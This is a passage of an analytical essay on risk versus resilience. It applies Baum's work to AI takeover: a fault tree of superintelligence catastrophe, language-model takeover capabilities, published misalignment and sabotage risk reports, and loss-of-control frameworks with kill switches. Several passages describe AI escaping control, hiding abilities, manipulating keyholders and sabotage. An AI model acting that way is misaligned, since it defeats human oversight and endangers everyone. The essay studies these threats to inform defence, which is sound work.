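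The cautionary principle is a counterpart to redundancy within the risk paradigm. As Aven and Thekdi describe it, people should take precautions or avoid an activity if its consequences are uncertain and could be serious. A company that decides not to release a new chemical lowers the probability of harms that its chemists never thought of. Planners can therefore reduce both the probability and the severity of some unidentified threats. This is closer to Baum's idea of comparable suitability than his word "impossible" suggests.

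Known threats can also help planners choose among general measures. Baum and colleagues reasoned that because so many known catastrophes would disrupt food supplies, unknown ones probably would too. This is a rough risk assessment that supports a resilience measure. It could be wrong about any particular unknown catastrophe, but it gives planners a reason to store food rather than other supplies.

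Barth and Schreft (2025) make a stronger case for resilience in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper that does not speak for the institution. They define a black swan as an unknown unknown, an event that has very large effects and that people had not conceived to be possible. Markets cannot price such an event, and may make matters worse by pricing risks with the wrong model. Before 2008, for example, the insurer AIG sold a lot of protection against losses on mortgage securities because it thought a nationwide fall in house prices was very unlikely.

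Barth and Schreft conclude that nobody can prevent new black swans, so governments should make the financial system better able to withstand them. They want policies that adapt to changing conditions, apply widely and protect the system as a whole. One example is the rule that halts US stock trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 percent in a day. The rule works even if nobody knows why prices are falling, which is an advantage when the cause is new.

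Their definition of a black swan is looser than Baum's idea of a completely unknown threat. They include events that someone had thought of, as long as people badly misunderstood what those events would mean. One of their examples is the COVID-19 pandemic, although people had plenty of information about earlier pandemics. Baum would say that this was enough to start a risk analysis.

People may also be able to make black swans less likely. Barth and Schreft argue that these events are more likely in complex systems whose parts keep changing in response to one another. If so, simplifying finance might make them rarer, even though nobody could say which ones it had prevented. Their proposals also require some judgment of risk, because they say policymakers must weigh the cost of resilience against the risk of reaching a "cliff", the point at which the system is too damaged to function. Aven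 makes a similar argument about limited budgets.

Manheim cites Baum in support of resilience alone, but quotes only the first half of Baum's sentence. In the second half, Baum wrote that the limited information available "enables the use of both paradigms". The omission matters because, just before the quotation, Manheim says that existing methods for estimating existential risk do not suit systemic or unknown threats.

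Manheim also gives a reason to keep studying particular threats. He argues that if failures became easy to anticipate, engineers could replace expensive general resilience with cheaper backups designed for those failures.

### Moral hazard

Preparing for a catastrophe can also change how likely it is. In this debate, moral hazard is the worry that people who expect to survive a disaster will try less hard to prevent it. Baum gives the example of civil defense against nuclear war, which led to fears that governments would try to fight and win such a war instead of preventing it.

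If shelters reduced the deaths in a nuclear war by 20 percent, but confidence in them made war 25 percent more likely, expected deaths would not change, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In general, a measure that cuts severity by a fraction s stops helping once it raises the probability by s/(1 − s). Moral hazard therefore matters most when preparation reduces severity only slightly. For example, a measure that cuts severity by 1 percent would do net harm if it raised the probability by slightly more than 1 percent.

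Baum thinks the effect is probably limited for global catastrophes, because people find them so horrible that prevention seems the only sensible policy. His own example weakens this argument, since nuclear war is a global catastrophe and civil defense still caused concern. He acknowledges that nobody has studied the effect rigorously. It would be hard to measure, because estimates of the probability of nuclear war already differ by a factor of 100, so a 25 percent rise would be undetectable.

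He also describes a subtler form of the problem. Some researchers argue that human extinction is in a different category of importance from catastrophes that leave survivors. Baum replies that this assumes civilization would fully recover from the lesser catastrophes, and cites a 2018 study, on which he was lead author, that found no empirical support for the assumption. People who take recovery for granted may do too little to prevent disasters short of extinction.

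Barth and Schreft are less worried about moral hazard in finance. Governments rescue firms in a general crisis, so a firm hoping for a rescue would have to take on a lot of the risk that causes the next crisis, an idea they call "farfetched". They think fear of falling behind competitors is a more likely reason for firms to take risks. Yet they also propose that all companies with limited liability build up emergency savings, partly to offset the excessive risk-taking that government support can encourage.

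Preparation can also change the probability of deliberate attacks. Chatterjee, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Risk‐Resilience Feedback to Assure Critical Societal Functions*, imagine a supply network in which one supplier is well protected, so attackers turn to another. The protected supplier and a factory with spare capacity can then limit the shortages. Analysts who held the probability of an attack on each supplier fixed would miss this shift. Chatterjee and colleagues say researchers have not fully worked out how risk and resilience affect each other.

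This is a good reason to manage the two together. PreventionWeb's *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience*, a summary of the paper by Logan and colleagues, says that measures taken before and after an event are highly interdependent. One ministry could build good shelters while another negotiated arms reductions, and they might not notice that the shelters had made the negotiations harder.

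## Applying the argument to AI, 2017 to 2026

In 2015 Baum claimed that people can quantify the risk from superintelligence, at least roughly, and that lowering its probability may achieve more than raising resilience. No AI system at the time came close to the threat he described. He has since attempted the risk analysis himself, and other researchers have begun to assess real AI systems and to plan for losing control of them.

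### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum broke the risk into steps in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016, in print 2017). People build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces a more capable AI, and the process repeats until the result is a superintelligence. The superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and then uses that advantage in a way that causes a global catastrophe.

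Barrett and Baum drew this as a fault tree, the kind of diagram that nuclear engineers use. Catastrophe is at the top, and it occurs only if six conditions all hold:

- Superintelligence can arise through self-improvement.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so nothing stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage.
- Human efforts to give the AI safe goals fail, or nobody makes any.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
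- Nobody deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The probability of catastrophe is therefore a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the probability that one condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. Barrett and Baum did not assign values because many were highly uncertain. This uncertainty has a large effect on the result, since the probability of catastrophe would be 1.6 percent if every p were 0.5 and 53 percent if every p were 0.9.

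The tree is still useful without numbers. A measure that halves one of the six probabilities and leaves the others unchanged also halves the total, whatever the total is. Planners could use this to compare two safety measures of similar cost, much as the town below the dam could rank its options. They could not use it to decide how to divide spending between AI and pandemics.

The model's measures include safety research, restrictions built into the AI, and review boards that could stop risky projects. Barrett and Baum left out containment by the rest of society, such as shutting down networks. Their model therefore covers prevention much better than resilience.

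Later work has mostly kept the steps without adding numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traced step-by-step pathways for six kinds of AI risk and noted that AI risk management puts less emphasis on quantitative models.

### Baum's assessment of language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gave Baum something real to assess. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared what these models could do with what an AI might need in order to take over the world. He drew six capabilities from earlier research: improving itself, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and doing economically productive work. The seventh characteristic was having goals that would lead to a catastrophic takeover. He combined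 them in a simple equation:

R = P_T × P_K

Here P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities. P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if the AI is able to take over. Baum called the model "lightly structured" because it was not complete or precise enough to produce a full estimate.

Baum judged that P_T was low, and perhaps very low, for the models of the time. They were weakest at planning. When researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that would still make sense with the words reversed, one of its answers was "We need both to survive", which makes no sense in reverse. The models also fell well short in self-improvement, hacking and technology research. Baum did not put P_T at zero, because the models might have had abilities that nobody had found or that they were hiding, and a takeover might require less than researchers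 supposed.

He was less sure about future models. Shortages of training data and computing power might hold them back, as might limits in deep learning, the technique behind them. But experts disagreed about those limits, and earlier models had surprised their developers. He also warned against asking experts for the missing probabilities, since there may be nobody with expert knowledge of them.

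This only partly bears out his 2015 view that the risk can be quantified. Baum could say that the risk was low and that larger models might pose more, but not whether "low" meant one in a hundred or one in a million, a difference that matters a great deal when the event could kill everyone. Other people do give numerical estimates, which they call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes these as best guesses and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Kaplan and Garrick would accept a best guess as a probability, since they treated probability as a degree of belief. Aven would also want to know how strong the evidence behind the guess was, and here the evidence is weak.

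### What has changed since 2024

Baum's assessment of the models is now out of date. He wrote that he would be much more concerned if existing language models were doing most of the cutting-edge work on new ones. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

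The gaps in planning and hacking have narrowed too. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Baum had described language models as tools that human hackers could use, but that would need further abilities to carry out attacks by themselves. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

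These changes make P_T higher than it was in 2024, though nobody knows by how much, since Baum's list of capabilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. They are also the warning signs he told governments to watch for. He had advised against extreme measures, such as a global moratorium backed by military force, largely because the models of the time were far from being able to take over. But he thought clear warning signs could justify stronger steps, including halting further development until the danger was resolved.

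### How confident METR was

The fullest recent evidence comes from AI developers and the outsiders who check their work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the AI company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the question into separate claims and rates most of them in words. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they do have it, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

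A reader can turn these grades into rough numbers, as Baum would recommend. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 to 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 55 to 75 percent. The chance that the misalignment exists and mitigation would fail is then between 0.25 and 2.25 percent. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, and another reader could reasonably choose different values. The calculation also leaves out whether the model is capable of causing a catastrophe.

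In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

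The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. It did not redact anything, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In Baum's notation, METR's reassurance came almost entirely from P_T rather than P_K. If P_T is 1 percent, the risk cannot exceed 1 percent, however dangerous the model's goals are. If P_T rises to 50 percent, the risk could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent, depending on goals that nobody can reliably check. Uncertainty about goals therefore matters more as models become more capable, and capability is the factor that has been changing fastest.

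METR published two further studies in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff saw much more of the company's private data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Even before the redactions, much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

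Baum was right that analysts can say something useful about AI risk. METR's reviewers could judge the risk low, explain why, and identify what would change their minds. But outsiders cannot check much of the evidence, and a judgment based on the models of July 2026 may not hold for later models.

### When defenders can cope

Baum's pessimism about resilience applied to an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. Most of the harm from AI today comes from people who use it against defenders who can still fight back. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC said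 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment in resilience. Baum would count much of that investment as both prevention and resilience. A hospital can make a break-in less likely by installing security updates promptly, and can recover faster if it keeps offline copies of its records. The finding that good practice prevents attacks is evidence mainly for measures like prompt updates, and doesn't show how well organizations recover once an attacker is inside.

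The finding also covers only the attacks the NCSC knows about, many of which used cheap open models rather than the strongest systems. A week later the agency described the AI Security Institute's test result as "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Ordinary defenses still work, but defenders have less time to put them in place. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access, so the test did not show that alert defenders would lose.

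In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), of the research organization RAND, makes a wider case for resilience to threats of this kind. He expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life because companies and governments are adding unpredictable systems to infrastructure that is already complex and tightly connected. He therefore argues that countries should compete for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse, and that resilience and risk management together can give them an advantage.

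Suppose one country adopts advanced AI two years before another. Both gain $100 billion a year from it, but accidents cost the first country $40 billion a year and the second, which prepared better, only $20 billion. By the time the second country adopts AI, the first is $120 billion ahead. The second then closes the gap by $20 billion a year and catches up six years after adopting AI.

Jackson supports his argument with reports of real incidents and a survey in which only one in five firms said they had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. But he compares strategies using hypothetical futures, and he does not measure how much a given investment in resilience would save. He also limits the argument to outcomes between great abundance and extinction. His case for resilience therefore does not contradict Baum's, since a country can overtake its rivals only if countries survive the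 catastrophe.

### When AI overpowers everyone

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote about the other extreme in his answer to a survey on how societies could become resilient to AI. Krueger (2026) expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless people change course, and thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. He argues that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

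This is close to Baum's conclusion about vastly more powerful opponents, although Krueger is much more confident that the danger is near. A ban would address the second condition in Barrett and Baum's tree by keeping people from building the seed AI.

But the argument doesn't show that resilience is a waste of effort today. Even if extinction were 60 percent likely, people would survive in the other 40 percent of cases, and many of them might live through cyberattacks and accidents that preparation could have made less harmful. Krueger's point is stronger as a claim about priorities. If politicians have time for only one major AI policy, a resilience program could displace a ban that would do more good. It could also encourage the moral hazard that worried critics of civil defense.

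Baum pointed out that enforcing a moratorium by military force could raise the risk of nuclear war, since some leading AI developers are in nuclear-armed countries. Krueger does not propose force, but any ban would need a way to deal with countries that refused to comply.

### Between the two

The hardest cases lie between a hacker whom good practice would stop and a superintelligence that nobody could resist. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) offers a framework for them. It considers AI systems operating outside anyone's control, and separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". Gruetzemacher thinks the main purpose of resilience is to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones before they happen.

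He argues that people can do this without outsmarting a superintelligence, by building systems around physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get past. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment under human control. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches that no hacker could bypass, and restarting them could require two people. An AI trying to take over would then have to depend on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help.

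Gruetzemacher calls such measures "politically tractable", unlike a pause in AI development. Measures that governments could easily start may still fail, and he presents his conceptual framework without testing it. His examples also assume that systems secure today would remain secure against a superintelligence, which is much of what a skeptic would dispute. Even if a code is mathematically unbreakable, a superintelligence might manipulate the people who hold the key or the factory that makes the chip. He acknowledges that many of the measures may do little unless countries adopt them worldwide.

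Whether this is resilience in Baum's sense depends on which event is meant, as it did with food reserves. A shutdown switch reduces the severity of an AI's escape from control, but not its probability. It also lowers the probability that people lose control permanently. Baum's advice to concentrate on probability could therefore support some of the measures that Gruetzemacher calls resilience.

A second kind of resilience in the framework would make drastic countermeasures less harmful. To stop a dangerous AI, governments might have to shut down data centers, networks or even power supplies, which could itself be a catastrophe. Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill many people may hesitate for too long.

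Suppose a shutdown would cost C, would certainly work, and would prevent a loss of L if the threat is real. A government that compares expected losses should act when the probability p that the threat is real satisfies:

p > C / L

If the shutdown would cost $100 billion and the AI could do $1 trillion of damage, the government should act once p passes 10 percent. Preparations that halve the cost of the shutdown lower that threshold to 5 percent, so the government can act on weaker evidence and therefore probably sooner. The government would also respond to more false alarms, though each would do less harm.

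Unlike a volcanic winter, a network shutdown would let crops keep growing, but the computers that direct food deliveries might be off. The shutdown might have to last until people had removed the AI, because a contained AI might resume its activity when the networks came back. Food stocks close to where people live would let a government keep the networks off for longer.

These measures could all delay a determined superintelligence, even if they could not stop it forever. How much the delay helps depends on what people can do in that time. Suppose an AI needs 10 days to spread beyond the reach of any shutdown, and its developers need 12 days to notice and respond. Defenses that slow the AI by five days would prevent a disaster. If the developers needed a month, the same defenses would only postpone it. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection, though METR's doubts about Anthropic's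 monitoring suggest that detection could be the weak point.

Barrett and Baum distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself too quickly for people to intervene, from a "soft takeoff", which leaves people time to respond. Resilience has the most to offer in a soft takeoff. Gruetzemacher hopes that strong defenses would also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, since it could not be sure of success. Deterrence could work only while the attempt might still fail. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be impossible to deter.

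Baum's 2024 paper describes one kind of AI takeover that involves no sudden attack. People hand more and more of the economy to AI because it works well, until they can no longer remove it without great suffering. Resilience could matter a great deal in the early years of this process. For example, a power company can still switch its AI off if it keeps staff who practice running the grid by hand. Baum's 2015 argument started from an AI already vastly more powerful than humanity, but in this scenario people's preparations would help determine whether AI ever became that powerful.
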